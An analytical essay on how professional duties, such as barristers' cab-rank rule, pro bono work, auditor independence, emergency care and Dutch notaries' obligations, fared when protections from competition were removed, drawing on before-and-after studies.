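English barristers specialise in arguing cases in court, and clients usually reach them through a solicitor, the lawyer who runs the case. The cab-rank rule obliges a self-employed barrister to take any case in a field they practise in, whatever they think of the client, if they have the time and the fee is a proper one. *The Cab Rank Rule* (Flood and Hviid, 2013), a study for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of English lawyers, traces the idea to a Scottish court in 1532. It also recounts how John Cook prosecuted Charles I after other lawyers had left town to avoid being asked. When the monarchy returned, Cook pleaded that an advocate had to accept any brief that came with a proper fee, but he was executed.

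Barristers were protected by a near-monopoly on speaking in the higher courts until Parliament passed the Courts and Legal Services Act 1990, which let solicitors qualify to appear there. During the bill's passage, the Bar (the barristers' profession) lobbied the House of Lords to put these solicitor-advocates under a cab-rank rule too. The House of Commons then added exceptions that, in Flood and Hviid's account, effectively nullified that requirement. By 2012 some 5,200 solicitor-advocates were free to choose their clients, while about 12,400 self-employed barristers were still bound by the rule. The rule also does not cover clients who approach a barrister directly. *Fresh cab-rank rule row as LSB approves public access reforms* (Legal Futures, 2013) reported that the Legal Services Board criticised this omission when it approved wider direct access.

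A clerk, whose job is to find barristers work and negotiate their fees, described cream-skimming in an interview with Flood. When solicitors could not appear in court, they passed on the barrister's fee, so they might as well hire the best advocate available. Once they could keep the fee, they considered whether they could make a profit by handling the hearing themselves. The cases they sent to barristers were often in distant courts with uncertain fees, and barristers then had a duty to accept them.

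But the biggest exception to the rule had more to do with low government fees than with new competitors. Until the early 2000s the Bar's code automatically treated legal aid fees, which the state pays for clients who cannot afford a lawyer, as proper. The profession ended this for family cases in 2001 and for criminal defence in 2003 because it thought the fees too low. Since then barristers have been able to turn such clients away without breaking the rule. Competition may have played some part, since a government that can also hire solicitor-advocates has less reason to raise its rates, but low rates alone would have been enough to prompt the change.

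Flood and Hviid report that in some cases where the defendant could choose a jury trial, and did so but pleaded guilty on the first day, the defence advocate got £203 plus tax for all work up to then, including bail applications and earlier hearings. Several clerks said they avoided such low-paid work where they could. A barrister's clerk can also avoid a case by saying the barrister's diary is full or by asking for a higher fee. Some groups of barristers work only for the defence, or only for parents in care proceedings, so solicitors know not to send them the other side's cases.

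Flood and Hviid concluded that the rule was redundant. They argued that notorious defendants attract lawyers because their cases bring publicity, and that most people who can't get a lawyer can't afford one, which the rule does not change. They proposed keeping the rule only as a principle that would apply to every provider of legal services.

They also called the rule unenforceable, on shaky evidence. They wrote in their summary that nobody had ever been disciplined under it, but in their note on methods they described a barrister, Mark Mullins, who was reprimanded and billed £1,000 for refusing a gay asylum seeker's case. Three commercial barristers pointed this out in *The "Cab Rank Rule"* (2013), a reply they wrote unpaid for the Bar Standards Board, the barristers' regulator. They found six complaints in the regulator's database, of which only the one against Mullins had succeeded. They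 thought that so few complaints might mean the rule was working, and each could remember taking a case because of it.

Six complaints could mean either that barristers obey the rule or that breaches go unnoticed, because a client who hears that a barrister is busy will rarely learn otherwise. There is only one known finding of a breach, and the penalty was £1,000, so fear of losing the licence cannot be what makes barristers obey. If they do obey, they do so out of habit and regard for colleagues, the support that Goode and Parsons described. A 2010 YouGov survey of 1,913 barristers, which Flood and Hviid cite, suggests how that support might weaken. In the survey, 63 per cent called the rule important in choosing a business structure, but those interested in the new structures cared about it less.

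The reply makes a better argument from commercial work. Banks and insurers would like the barristers they use never to act against them, and some offer to pay for such a promise. The Bar's professional body told its members in 2005 that agreeing would be improper. Solicitors have no such rule, and their regulator had begun to hire for its disciplinary cases only those solicitors who promised not to act against it. Some large law firms reputedly refuse all cases against banks. Barristers and solicitors work in the same market, and they differ as we would expect if the rule had an effect. But the evidence is anecdotal, and solicitors' firms have other reasons to avoid offending a bank, such as the much larger volume of work they do for it.

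India has a cab-rank rule, but after a gang rape and murder in Delhi in 2012, a local bar association urged its members not to defend the accused. Flood and Hviid wrote that the men found lawyers anyway, but wrongly said that India had no such rule. The three barristers point out that the national Bar Council made the local association withdraw its statement, so one professional body enforced the duty against another.

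The rule's supporters had little other evidence. Baroness Deech, who chaired the Bar Standards Board, told the Law Society Gazette that there was no evidence that the rule did any harm. Flood answered, in Legal Futures' *Flood stokes cab-rank rule argument*, that the Bar was relying on assertions. Nobody had counted refused cases, so both were right, and the Bar kept the rule.

The duty was not secure under the monopoly either. In the 1970s, when barristers were still almost the only lawyers allowed to argue cases in the higher courts, so few were willing to defend the Birmingham Six, who were accused of IRA bombings, that the Bar Council had to appeal for volunteers. Anyone who blames solicitor-advocates for weakening the duty has to account for this earlier reluctance.

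Parliament opened the market again with the Legal Services Act 2007, which allows people who are not lawyers to own law firms. The solicitors' regulator licensed its first such firms in 2012, including the legal arm of the Co-operative Group, best known for its supermarkets. Legal Futures' *End of the line for the cab-rank rule?* reported that Flood and Hviid wanted their principle of accepting all clients to cover these firms. The Act instead requires everyone who exercises a right to appear in court to act with independence in the interests of justice, and it forbids outside owners from causing a firm's lawyers to break their professional duties. The duty of candour towards the court therefore applied to new entrants who did court work, while the duty to accept unwanted clients remained with barristers.

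### Free work by American lawyers

American lawyers have no cab-rank rule and may refuse almost anyone. The public-service duty they talk about most is pro bono work, which is free work for people who cannot pay. The licence and rules against price competition and advertising used to protect lawyers, but the Supreme Court removed most of those rules in two cases.

A couple named Goldfarb needed a lawyer to check the title of a house they were buying in Virginia. They wrote to 36 lawyers, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less than the minimum fee published by the county bar. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the fee schedule was price-fixing and that the learned professions had no general exemption from competition law. Two years later, in *Bates v. State Bar of Arizona*, it ruled that Arizona could not punish two lawyers for advertising the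 prices of routine services such as uncontested divorces. The state bar had argued that advertising would destroy lawyers' sense of serving the public. The Court thought the connection "severely strained" and observed that bankers and engineers advertised without losing their dignity.

The professional duty grew on paper afterwards, though it should have shrunk if the bar was right. The American Bar Association's 1969 code said only that every lawyer should find time to serve the disadvantaged. In 1983 the association gave the duty its own rule, Model Rule 6.1. Since 1993 the rule has stated that lawyers should aspire to at least 50 hours of free work a year, and that nobody should face discipline for falling short. An early draft of the 1983 rules would have made some free work compulsory, but the drafters dropped that requirement after lawyers objected.

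A profession can easily write down a larger duty while doing less of it, particularly when critics have begun to call it a trade. Finding out whether lawyers did more or less free work after *Bates* requires surveys of their hours. The texts do show that the profession continued to affirm the duty under competition, and that its members would not accept an enforceable version.

New York came closest to enforcement. Since 2015, people who qualify there by examination have had to complete 50 hours of free work before admission, so the burden falls entirely on people who are not yet lawyers. New York compels only the first 50 of the 2,000 hours that a lawyer would give by following the Model Rule for a forty-year career. The requirement may form a habit early, as Goode's account of training would suggest, but it is also what one would expect from a profession that can shift its duties onto newcomers.

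Political pressure has redirected the duty more abruptly than competition did. In 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against several large law firms that had employed his opponents or represented clients he disliked. The orders threatened the firms' clients, security clearances and access to federal buildings. Ten firms made agreements with the White House, promising about $1 billion of free legal work in total, according to CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million* (2026). Four others sued, and each won before a different federal judge. The government's appeal still appeared to be undecided in November 2026, when Simson reported on it in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (2026).

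Kirkland & Ellis, which had promised $125 million, told Congress that month that it had done more than 6,000 hours of free work for clients including the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and the Postal Service. It valued that work at $11.8 million, or nearly $2,000 an hour. By the end of September it had also spent 15,469 hours on causes the president had named, such as help for veterans. The firm said that it had kept complete discretion and had turned down some requests, including ones concerning the census and the renaming of the Kennedy Center, without suffering for it. This account comes from the firm's own lawyer, who was answering hostile members of Congress. Law360 Pulse's *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals* reports that the White House must now produce its records of the agreements. Those records may show whether other firms were as free to refuse.

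The Commerce Department can pay for lawyers, so working for it is not a public-service duty in the sense used here, although a count of pro bono hours might well include it. These firms also hadn't lost any protection from competitors. They are among the most profitable in the world, and their profits gave the government something to threaten. The four firms that sued also had a lot to lose, so rent does not explain which firms gave in.

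### Auditors and the fall of Arthur Andersen

An auditor's duty to refuse false accounts protects the investors and lenders who rely on the audit, although the company pays for it. In 1984 the US Supreme Court called this role that of a "public watchdog". American auditors had unusually strong protection because only certified public accountants could sign an audit, and federal law since the 1930s had required publicly traded companies to buy one.

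Their professional body also had rules against bidding for one another's clients and against advertising. It dropped the bidding rule in 1972, under pressure from the Justice Department, and the advertising rule in 1978. Not many new firms entered afterwards, and mergers reduced the number large enough to audit the biggest companies from eight to five by 1998. But those firms now competed for clients, and some offered the first year's audit below cost in the hope of earning the money back later.

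Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* (1981) argued that the profit an auditor expects from later audits threatens its independence, rather than the low price of the first. An established auditor knows the client's books, so it can do next year's audit more cheaply than a rival and earn a profit on it. Firms give up some of that profit in advance by bidding low for the first audit, and the client can take the later profit away by changing auditors. In Klein and Leffler's model, future profit keeps a seller honest. Here it does the reverse, because a company with something to hide does not want an honest auditor.

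Consulting made the problem worse. Suppose an audit costs a firm $1 million and it charges $800,000, then earns $500,000 by advising the same client on computer systems. The firm now relies on the consulting to cover its $200,000 loss on the audit. The client can cancel the consulting quietly, whereas replacing an auditor requires a public announcement. This is an internal cross-subsidy, like the one that funded the law office's family cases. But unlike the house buyers who paid for those cases, the audit client has an interest in the outcome of the work it subsidizes.

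Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. Early the next year, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep such a risky client. They noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. Enron admitted to years of overstated profits in November 2001 and went bankrupt in December. Andersen's staff had meanwhile destroyed large quantities of Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm remained.

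Enron accounted for less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. Under the forfeiture model, a firm with that much to lose should have refused to sign off on Enron's accounts, even if the chance of exposure was small. But the career of the partner in charge of the audit depended mostly on that one client, and partners elsewhere, who would also lose if the firm collapsed, had little say. The value of a licence deters misconduct only if the people who make the decision would bear the loss themselves or are controlled by those who would.

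Beyond Enron, it is less clear how far low fees and consulting corrupted audits. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors. Mark DeFond and colleagues (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that consulting fees made no difference to whether auditors warned that a struggling client might fail. Court rulings and a statute in the 1990s had also made auditors harder to sue, so competition was not the only change.

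Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, made lead partners rotate every five years, and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards, inspects audits and can withdraw a firm's registration. The auditor's duty, which had rested largely on the profession's own discipline and the threat of lawsuits, now also depended on a public inspector.

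The chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, resigned in July 2025 at the request of Paul Atkins, the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members* (2026). The SEC later removed four of the five board members and cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million. Atkins presented the cut as a check on the board's power over audit firms and on the risk of excessive burdens, CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reported. It included $6 million from inspections and $4 million from enforcement, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*. The new chair is a retired partner of one of the four largest audit firms, and Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* predicted that the new board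 would reflect more of the profession's views.

Since then the board has eased its main standard on how firms control the quality of their work (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). The SEC approved the change in November 2026. The chair also wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' own systems (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). A better internal system could prevent more bad audits than occasional file checks would catch. But Andersen also had internal reviewers, and it removed one from Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

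The board still has its powers. *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026) notes that a federal court ruled for the board in September 2026 in a case arising from its discipline of two auditors. In November the board announced the largest mass revocation of registrations in its history, covering 97 firms, according to *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026). This suggests that the board has not simply stopped working, although the number of firms is not a measure of how many companies they audited. Any effect on audits will have come from a change of government policy, while the auditors' protection from competition has stayed much the same.

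### Doctors and emergency care

The American Medical Association (AMA) told doctors in its first code of ethics, in 1847, that their services to the poor should be "cheerfully and freely accorded". Medicine was then almost unregulated. By 1912 the states licensed doctors, and the AMA had begun to grade medical schools, many of which soon closed. Its 1912 code allowed physicians to choose whom to serve, though they should always respond in an emergency. The written duty had narrowed while protection from competition was growing, the opposite of what the functionalist bargain predicts.

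The AMA's code also restricted advertising and discouraged doctors from working for organisations that sold care at a fixed price. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, began a case against these rules in 1975 and ordered the AMA to abandon them in 1979. The Supreme Court split four to four in 1982, which left the order standing.

Within a few years, hospitals that turned away emergency patients had become a national scandal. *Transfers to a Public Hospital* (Schiff et al., 1986) studied 467 patients whom other hospitals had sent to Cook County Hospital in Chicago. The sending hospitals gave lack of insurance as the reason for 87 per cent of the transfers. About a quarter of the patients were unstable when they arrived, and only 6 per cent had consented in writing to the transfer. Transfers to Cook County had risen from about 1,300 in 1980 to almost 6,800 in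 1983.

The US Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) of 1986 requires hospitals that have an emergency department and take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for the elderly, to examine whoever comes in and stabilise anyone who has an emergency. They may transfer an unstable patient only if the patient asks or a doctor certifies that the benefits outweigh the risks. A hospital that breaks the law can face fines, lawsuits and exclusion from Medicare. Few hospitals could survive without Medicare patients, so the threat of exclusion works much like the threat to withdraw a valuable licence. But taking part in Medicare is valuable because Medicare is a large customer, so the threat can work even in a market open to new hospitals.

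EMTALA gave hospitals no money for the patients it required them to treat. Hospitals could recover the cost from better-insured patients, absorb it, or close the emergency department. Renee Hsia, Arthur Kellermann and Yu-Chu Shen (2011), in *Factors Associated With Closures of Emergency Departments in the United States*, found that the number of emergency departments outside rural areas fell from 2,446 in 1990 to 1,779 in 2009. Departments were more likely to close at hospitals with low profit margins, at for-profit hospitals and in more competitive markets. EMTALA may not have caused those closures, but the study suggests that competition can still weaken a statutory duty, because the law binds only providers who stay in the business.

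The statutory duty is also narrower than the customary one. It ends when the patient is stable, so a hospital must treat a diabetic crisis but need not provide the insulin that would prevent the next one. The statute also moved the main burden from the individual doctor to the hospital, which an inspector can find more easily.

### From custom into statute

Auditing and emergency care suggest a pattern in which a duty begins as professional custom, competition weakens the custom, and the legislature then writes the duty into law. The advocate's duty to the court partly fits this pattern, since Parliament included it in the Legal Services Act, which also opened law firms to new owners.

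Other cases do not fit this pattern. In 1990 Parliament considered a cab-rank rule for solicitor-advocates and weakened it until little was left. No American legislature has required practising lawyers in general to do 50 hours of pro bono work a year. Auditors already had one relevant statutory duty when Enron collapsed. Since 1995, Congress had required them to alert the SEC if a company failed to act on serious illegality they had found, but this did not prevent the failure.

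The duties that became law all involved a scandal with identifiable victims and a breach that an inspector can recognise. Enron's shareholders and the patients in Chicago could show what had happened to them. But a tenant who loses her home because no lawyer would take her case for free cannot point to a particular lawyer who failed her. Duties such as free representation can fade without anyone proposing a law, so a list of statutes will make it seem that customary duties become law more reliably than they do.

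The larger difficulty is that competition never changed alone.

| Duty | Protection that weakened | What else changed | What became of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English barristers: accept any client | Near-monopoly in the higher courts (1990) | Government held down legal aid fees | Rule kept, but most legal aid work exempt |
| American lawyers: free work | Fee schedules and advertising bans (1975–77) | Federal funding of legal aid began, then shrank | Larger on paper, still voluntary |
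| American auditors: refuse false accounts | Bans on bidding and advertising (1970s) | Consulting grew; auditors became harder to sue | Statute and public inspectors from 2002 |
| American doctors and hospitals: treat emergencies | AMA limits on advertising and contracts (1982) | Recession; insurers and Medicare paid less freely | Narrower duty in statute from 1986 |

The FTC opened medicine to competition in 1982, but that does not easily explain why hospitals were abandoning patients by 1983. Its order concerned doctors' advertising and contracts, whereas hospitals made the transfers, and the transfers were already rising before the Supreme Court ruled. Many workers had also lost their insurance in a recession at the time. Medicare's switch to fixed prices, another popular explanation, began only in October 1983, too late to explain most of the rise in Chicago.

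Nobody measured compliance with the duties before 1990, either. Flood and Hviid asked the Bar Council and the Crown Prosecution Service how often barristers handed cases back, and neither could supply figures. Without a count from that time, nobody can tell whether barristers later began to avoid unwelcome clients or always had. The effects of competition are easier to study when a single market changes at a known date, as when England let licensed conveyancers do the legal work on house sales and the Netherlands deregulated notaries' fees.

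## Before-and-after studies of professions opened to entry

Researchers have studied four such reforms closely enough to be useful: Dutch notaries, English conveyancing, German crafts, and pharmacies in Norway and Sweden. The Dutch reform comes closest to a test of the functionalist bargain, because the old fees were designed so that one kind of work subsidised another.

### Dutch notaries

A Dutch notary is a lawyer whom the Crown appoints to draw up documents with special legal force. By law, people need a notary's deed to transfer a house, take out a mortgage, make a will or set up a company. Notaries live on their clients' fees, but they must be impartial towards everyone involved in a transaction and must warn any party who does not understand what they are signing. They must also offer the full range of notarial work and, much like barristers under the cab-rank rule, may not turn anyone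 away without a good reason.

*Liberalisation of the Dutch notary profession* (Kuijpers, Noailly and Vollaard, 2005) describes how the notaries' association set national fees until 1999. The fee for a house transfer was a percentage of the price, so it rose with house prices even if the work stayed the same. Fees for family work, such as wills and marriage contracts, were fixed and fairly low, and income from property work subsidised them. The state also capped the number of notaries in each district.

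Experts disagreed about how much subsidy the family work needed. In 1994 the accountants KPMG, working for the government, concluded that family work as a whole made a profit, although wills and marriage contracts lost money. The notaries' association hired a rival firm, which estimated notaries' expenses at 30 per cent more than KPMG had. The association then filed a disciplinary complaint against KPMG and lost. The government concluded, partly from KPMG's figures, that it did not need to regulate fees.

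The new Notaries Act took effect in October 1999. It removed controls on fees for family and company work immediately. Property fees could vary within widening bands until July 2003, when the controls on those ended too. The number of notaries could grow by up to 10 per cent a year at first and without limit from 2003. The Act kept the duty to serve everyone and lengthened notaries' practical training from three years to six. Only notaries could do the reserved work, so the reform made them compete with one another but not with other businesses, such as supermarkets or software firms.

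In 2004 the justice minister asked a committee under the judge A. Hammerstein to evaluate the Act. Its report, *Het beste van twee werelden* (Commissie Evaluatie Wet op het notarisambt, 2005), gives these changes in average fees:

| Work | Change, 1999–2004 |
|---|---|
| Single will | +97% |
| Marriage contract with wills | +60% |
| Cohabitation contract | +39% |
| Transfer and mortgage, €113,500 house | +10% |
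| Transfer, €245,000 house | −10% |
| Transfer and mortgage, €363,000 house | −17% |
| Transfer and mortgage, €590,000 house | −36% |

Buyers of expensive houses largely stopped subsidising other people's wills, while buyers of the cheapest houses paid a little more. The average price of a will rose from €145 to €286. Economists had predicted the direction of these changes, but the government had expected fees for family services to rise only slightly. Part of the increase came from more complicated inheritance law and higher registration charges.

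The subsidy faded slowly. In 2002, three years after the reform, about 40 per cent of notaries still used property fees to support family work. By 2005 the committee found that hardly any did. Habit may explain the delay, but so may the limits on property fees, which were not fully lifted until the middle of 2003.

Notaries kept doing family work, although Members of Parliament had feared they would drop it altogether. According to Kuijpers and colleagues, 99 per cent of notaries still did some in 2001, and the committee found no large-scale withdrawal from it later. The number of registered wills rose from 234,700 in 1999 to 325,500 in 2003. Unlike the law office's family clients in the earlier example, most Dutch clients could pay the full cost, so notaries continued the work and charged them for it. The public lost a discount but could still get the service, although nobody counted the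 people who went without a will because of the price.

The Act capped fees for people on low incomes, but hardly anyone used the scheme, perhaps because ordinary fees were still below the cap. The duty to serve everyone became weaker because a notary who may set any price can accept every client in principle and still deter unwelcome ones with a high quote.

### What happened to the quality of notaries' work

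A careless deed can harm people outside the transaction, because later buyers and lenders rely on the land register. In *Competition and Quality in the Notary Profession*, Nahuis and Noailly (2005) measured the care taken by the same 734 notaries in 1995 and 2003 by counting how often the Land Registry asked each one to correct a deed. They then compared towns with one notary's office to towns with several.

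In 1995, notaries with local rivals made 14 per cent fewer corrections than those without, after allowing for the number of deeds and the size of the town. In 2003 they made 9 per cent more. When Nahuis and Noailly also allowed for factors such as local incomes and ages, the 2003 gap shrank to about 4 per cent and could easily have been due to chance, but the change between the two years remained statistically significant.

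The 9 per cent gap is small, at about a quarter of a correction per notary per year. The average notary made 3 corrections on 292 deeds in 1995 and 2.8 on 261 deeds in 2003, about 1 per cent in both years. In this count, a typing error also has the same weight as a serious legal flaw. Notaries in competitive towns may have become slightly less careful relative to notaries elsewhere, but the profession as a whole did not become noticeably more careless.

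It is also doubtful that competition was the cause. Nahuis and Noailly measured competition by how strongly an office's profits rose with its efficiency. By this measure, competition in local markets weakened between 1996 and 1999, and by 2002 it had only recovered to its 1996 level. Few new offices had opened, and the number of notaries grew from 1,318 to 1,440 in five years. The study was published by CPB, the government's economic research institute, which told Parliament that quality seemed to have slipped in ways clients could not see, but that the cause was unclear because competition had hardly increased (CPB, 2006). *Entry and competition in the Dutch notary profession* (Noailly and Nahuis, 2010), a later article, again found no significant change in how large a market had to be to support further offices, but the Tinbergen Institute lists it as withdrawn.

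Quebec, which deregulated notaries' fees in 1991, may better show the effects of strong competition. Opponents of the Dutch bill gave Parliament evidence that fees there fell dramatically and several measures of quality worsened. The minister replied that Quebec had 5.5 times as many notaries per head as the Netherlands and required only eight months of practical training. Given these differences, it is unclear whether competition or limited training lowered quality.

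Established Dutch notaries blamed the "price fighters", mostly new offices that competed on price and booked clients in half-hour slots. The Hammerstein committee had a research firm, EIM, check the accusation. About 1.5 per cent of deeds nationwide needed correction, and the cheap offices in the regions EIM examined did no worse than their neighbours on anything recorded in the registers. The cheap offices all did family work as well. They seemed to make money at their low prices because their owners accepted smaller incomes than notaries used to earn, giving up part of the old economic rent.

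Clients' average rating of their notaries barely changed in EIM's surveys, from 4.03 out of 5 in 1999 to 4.02 in 2002. But clients can judge friendliness and parking much better than they can judge legal advice, and the surveys began only in the year of the reform.

### Impartiality and advice

The evidence is more worrying for duties whose performance is not recorded in a register. Researchers led by Laclé asked 310 notaries and 193 junior notaries what their profession put first in practice. Three quarters said it put being an entrepreneur ahead of being a public official, and 68 per cent said it put the profit on a deed ahead of the deed's quality. Among the notaries, 59 per cent thought the profession cared more about keeping large clients than about protecting the weaker party. About half of all respondents believed weaker parties had become less well protected since 1999.

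Notaries may have been compromised in a similar way to auditors. A property developer with a hundred flats to sell can bring a notary a lot of business or take it elsewhere. Under fixed fees, the developer could not use that power to push down the price. The Hammerstein committee thought that free fees had made it easier for such clients to influence notaries. The person at risk is the buyer of a single flat, who needs the notary to point out an unfair clause.

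These answers are opinions about colleagues, and the respondents generally said that they kept to the rules themselves. They also agreed that the public side of the office should come first. Notaries who started before 1999 described current practice in the same way as those who started later. The norms seem to have survived as beliefs while the pressure to bend them grew for everyone. If duties lasted only as long as the generation trained in them, at least the older notaries would probably have reported a difference.

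The disciplinary record is consistent with that reading but doesn't prove it. Rulings by the disciplinary chambers doubled from about 150 in 1999 to 300 in 2003, and the share of complaints that led to a penalty stayed at about one in six. Complaints to the association fell over the same years, from 309 to 254. Rulings could have risen because misconduct increased or because rivals became more willing to complain. The committee heard that notaries still rarely reported one another, so the chambers probably saw only a fraction of the breaches.

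The average notary still made a profit of about €224,000 in 2003, so few can have lacked the money to carry out their duties. Most of the fall in profits since 1999 came from a weaker housing market, which cut the number of mortgage deeds from about 717,000 to 588,000.

In 2009 about two thirds of the country's 800 notary firms asked their association to campaign for minimum fees on property work, according to DutchNews' *Notaries call for minimum fees* (2009). They claimed that turnover per firm had fallen by 25 per cent that year and profits by 70 per cent, and they blamed both the recession and the price war. The firms had an obvious interest in overstating their losses. But the quality studies stop years before 2009, so they cover the period when notaries could most easily afford to do careful work.

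The Hammerstein committee had already rejected a return to fixed fees except in an emergency. It wanted audits of the deeds themselves, stronger powers of investigation, fines, and different people to supervise notaries and to judge them. An amended Act, in force since 2013, extended the Financial Supervision Office's oversight from notaries' finances to their conduct and let the disciplinary chambers impose fines. In the terms of the forfeiture model, the Netherlands raised the chance of being caught and the penalty for it, but left the rent at the level set by competition.

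### House sales in England

Solicitors in England and Wales had a monopoly on paid conveyancing, the preparation of documents that transfer a house. Conveyancing brought in about half of their income in the 1970s. When a Royal Commission under Sir Henry Benson examined legal services, defenders of the monopoly argued that this income supported less profitable legal work. A majority of the commission recommended in 1979 that solicitors keep the monopoly.

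The Administration of Justice Act 1985 ended solicitors' monopoly on conveyancing by creating licensed conveyancers, specialists with a shorter training and their own regulator. The first of them began work in 1987. In *The Impact of Competition on Pricing and Quality of Legal Services*, Simon Domberger and Avrom Sherr (1989) studied the years around the government's announcement of the change. They found that solicitors' fees fell, that the extra charge for expensive houses shrank, and that clients became more satisfied. Most of this happened before any licensed conveyancer started work, so the threat of entry seems to have been enough. However, solicitors had also won the right to advertise in 1984, and the monopoly ended throughout England and Wales at once, leaving no unreformed region for comparison.

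The gains for house buyers may not have lasted. In *Deregulation of Conveyancing Markets in England and Wales* (1994), Frank Stephen, James Love and Alan Paterson found that by 1992 licensed conveyancers were no longer clearly cheaper than solicitors. In *Competition in Professional Services Markets*, Van den Bergh and Montangie conclude from the English and Dutch reforms that deregulation does not guarantee lower prices. They also think the Dutch experience justifies concern about quality and integrity, which seems reasonable for integrity but a little strong for quality.

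None of this tests the claim that conveyancing paid for other work. The satisfied clients were house buyers, but the people who were supposed to lose were those with unprofitable cases. Government spending on legal aid also grew quickly after the reform, so the number of poor clients with a lawyer could have risen even if solicitors cut back on work below cost. A proper test would need firms' accounts for each type of case from before and after 1984.

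### Apprentices in the German crafts

Training successors is one of the duties a competitive firm has most reason to avoid. A tiler may spend three years teaching an apprentice and then lose her to a competitor that paid nothing for her training. The tiler bears much of the cost of training that benefits the whole trade.

German craftspeople traditionally needed a master's certificate to run their own firm, and preparing for it included learning to teach apprentices. In January 2004 the government dropped the requirement in 53 of 94 trades, including tiling. The number of firms in those trades grew from about 75,000 to more than 200,000 within a decade. Davud Rostam-Afschar (2014), in *Entry Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, compared them with the 41 trades that kept the requirement and found that the reform substantially increased the number of people setting up on their own.

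The European Union's enlargement in May 2004 complicates the comparison. For several years afterwards, most citizens of the eight central and eastern European countries that joined could work freely in Germany only if they were self-employed, and craft rules made it far easier for a Polish tiler to open a business than for a Polish electrician. Some of the new firms therefore resulted as much from immigration rules as from craft rules.

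Petrik Runst and Jörg Thomä (2022), in *Does Occupational Deregulation Affect In-Company Vocational Training?*, found that training declined in the opened trades relative to those that stayed protected. Their research institute in Göttingen receives some of its money from the crafts' own organisations, which wanted the master requirement back. A more serious problem is that the government kept the requirement where firms trained many apprentices, as well as where the work was dangerous. The comparison group was therefore selected partly for the behaviour that the study measures, and training in those trades might have declined less even if they had been opened too.

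Even so, a fall is easy to explain, because many of the new firms were one-person businesses whose owners had neither the time nor the qualification to teach. Established masters could train as many apprentices as before while firms that trained apprentices did a smaller share of the trade's work.

Construction already had a training levy that might have prevented it. Building firms pay the levy into a common fund, which reimburses much of what they spend on training. But the levy was a percentage of employees' wages, so a tiler who worked alone paid nothing.

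In 2020 the government restored the master requirement in 12 of the 53 trades, including tiling and organ building. Supporters cited the loss of training, but the official grounds for choosing those 12 were mainly danger and cultural heritage. Firms that had opened without a master could continue operating, so any recovery in training will be slow. The pandemic began within weeks of the change, which makes data from the first years almost useless for measuring that recovery.

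### Pharmacies in Norway and Sweden

Pharmacies have a duty to serve places where few customers live and to give advice even when it may lose them a sale. In 2001 Norway let non-pharmacists own pharmacies and open them where they liked. Three chains linked to drug wholesalers soon owned most of the country's pharmacies. In 2009 Sweden ended the monopoly that a state company had held since 1971 and sold about half of the company's pharmacies to private owners, mostly chains.

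Both countries then got more pharmacies. Sweden went from about 930 to more than 1,200 within a few years, and opening hours became longer. *Does Deregulation in Community Pharmacy Impact Accessibility of Medicines, Quality of Pharmacy Services and Costs?* (Sabine Vogler and colleagues, 2014) compared five European countries that had deregulated with four that had not, and found that new pharmacies mostly opened in towns, where people already had one nearby.

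That is cream-skimming, but the remote pharmacies did not close in large numbers. In Norway the chains agreed with the government to keep them open, and small pharmacies could get operating grants. In Sweden the buyers had to keep rural pharmacies open for three years, and the government introduced a subsidy for them in 2013, soon after that obligation ended. Neither country relied on the new owners' sense of duty, so the survival of rural pharmacies is not evidence that the owners had one.

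The state also kept regulating what pharmacies could earn on prescription medicines, so entrants could not undercut the old pharmacies on their main product and competed on location and opening hours instead. Economic rent was spread over more shops, but price competition did not eliminate it the way it eliminated much of the Dutch surplus on expensive houses.

Changes in the quality of advice are harder to measure. Both countries require qualified staff, which an inspector can check, but it is harder to check whether a pharmacist tells a customer that the cheap tablets they have at home would work just as well. Customers' own reports may not reveal the problem, because people who get bad advice politely usually say they are satisfied.

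### Rules, payments and what researchers could measure

| Duty | After the reform | Check or payment that covered entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch notaries: affordable family work | Wills cost twice as much | Fee cap for low incomes, little used |
| Dutch notaries: accurate deeds | Error rate about the same | Land Registry examines deeds |
| Dutch notaries: protect the weaker party | Probably weaker | Few inspections before 2013 |
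| English solicitors: unprofitable cases | Not measured | Legal aid |
| German crafts: train apprentices | Probably fell | Levy in construction, but not on one-person firms |
| Nordic pharmacies: serve remote places | Mostly held | Agreements and grants |

The duties that survived were those for which an authority checked the work or paid for the service. This fits the view that entry barriers were never essential and that a rule or payment covering everybody can replace them. But the Land Registry's checks and the requirement to keep rural pharmacies open are also how we know that those duties survived. We have no comparable record of how notaries treated the weaker party in a transaction, so better measurement might show that some unchecked duties survived too, or that they were already weak in 1995.

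Governments also chose where to intervene. They protected rural pharmacies because closures would have been visible and unpopular, and a duty that voters care about might have survived with less help. The German case somewhat weakens this objection. Training had strong political support, but the levy did little for it in a trade full of one-person firms.

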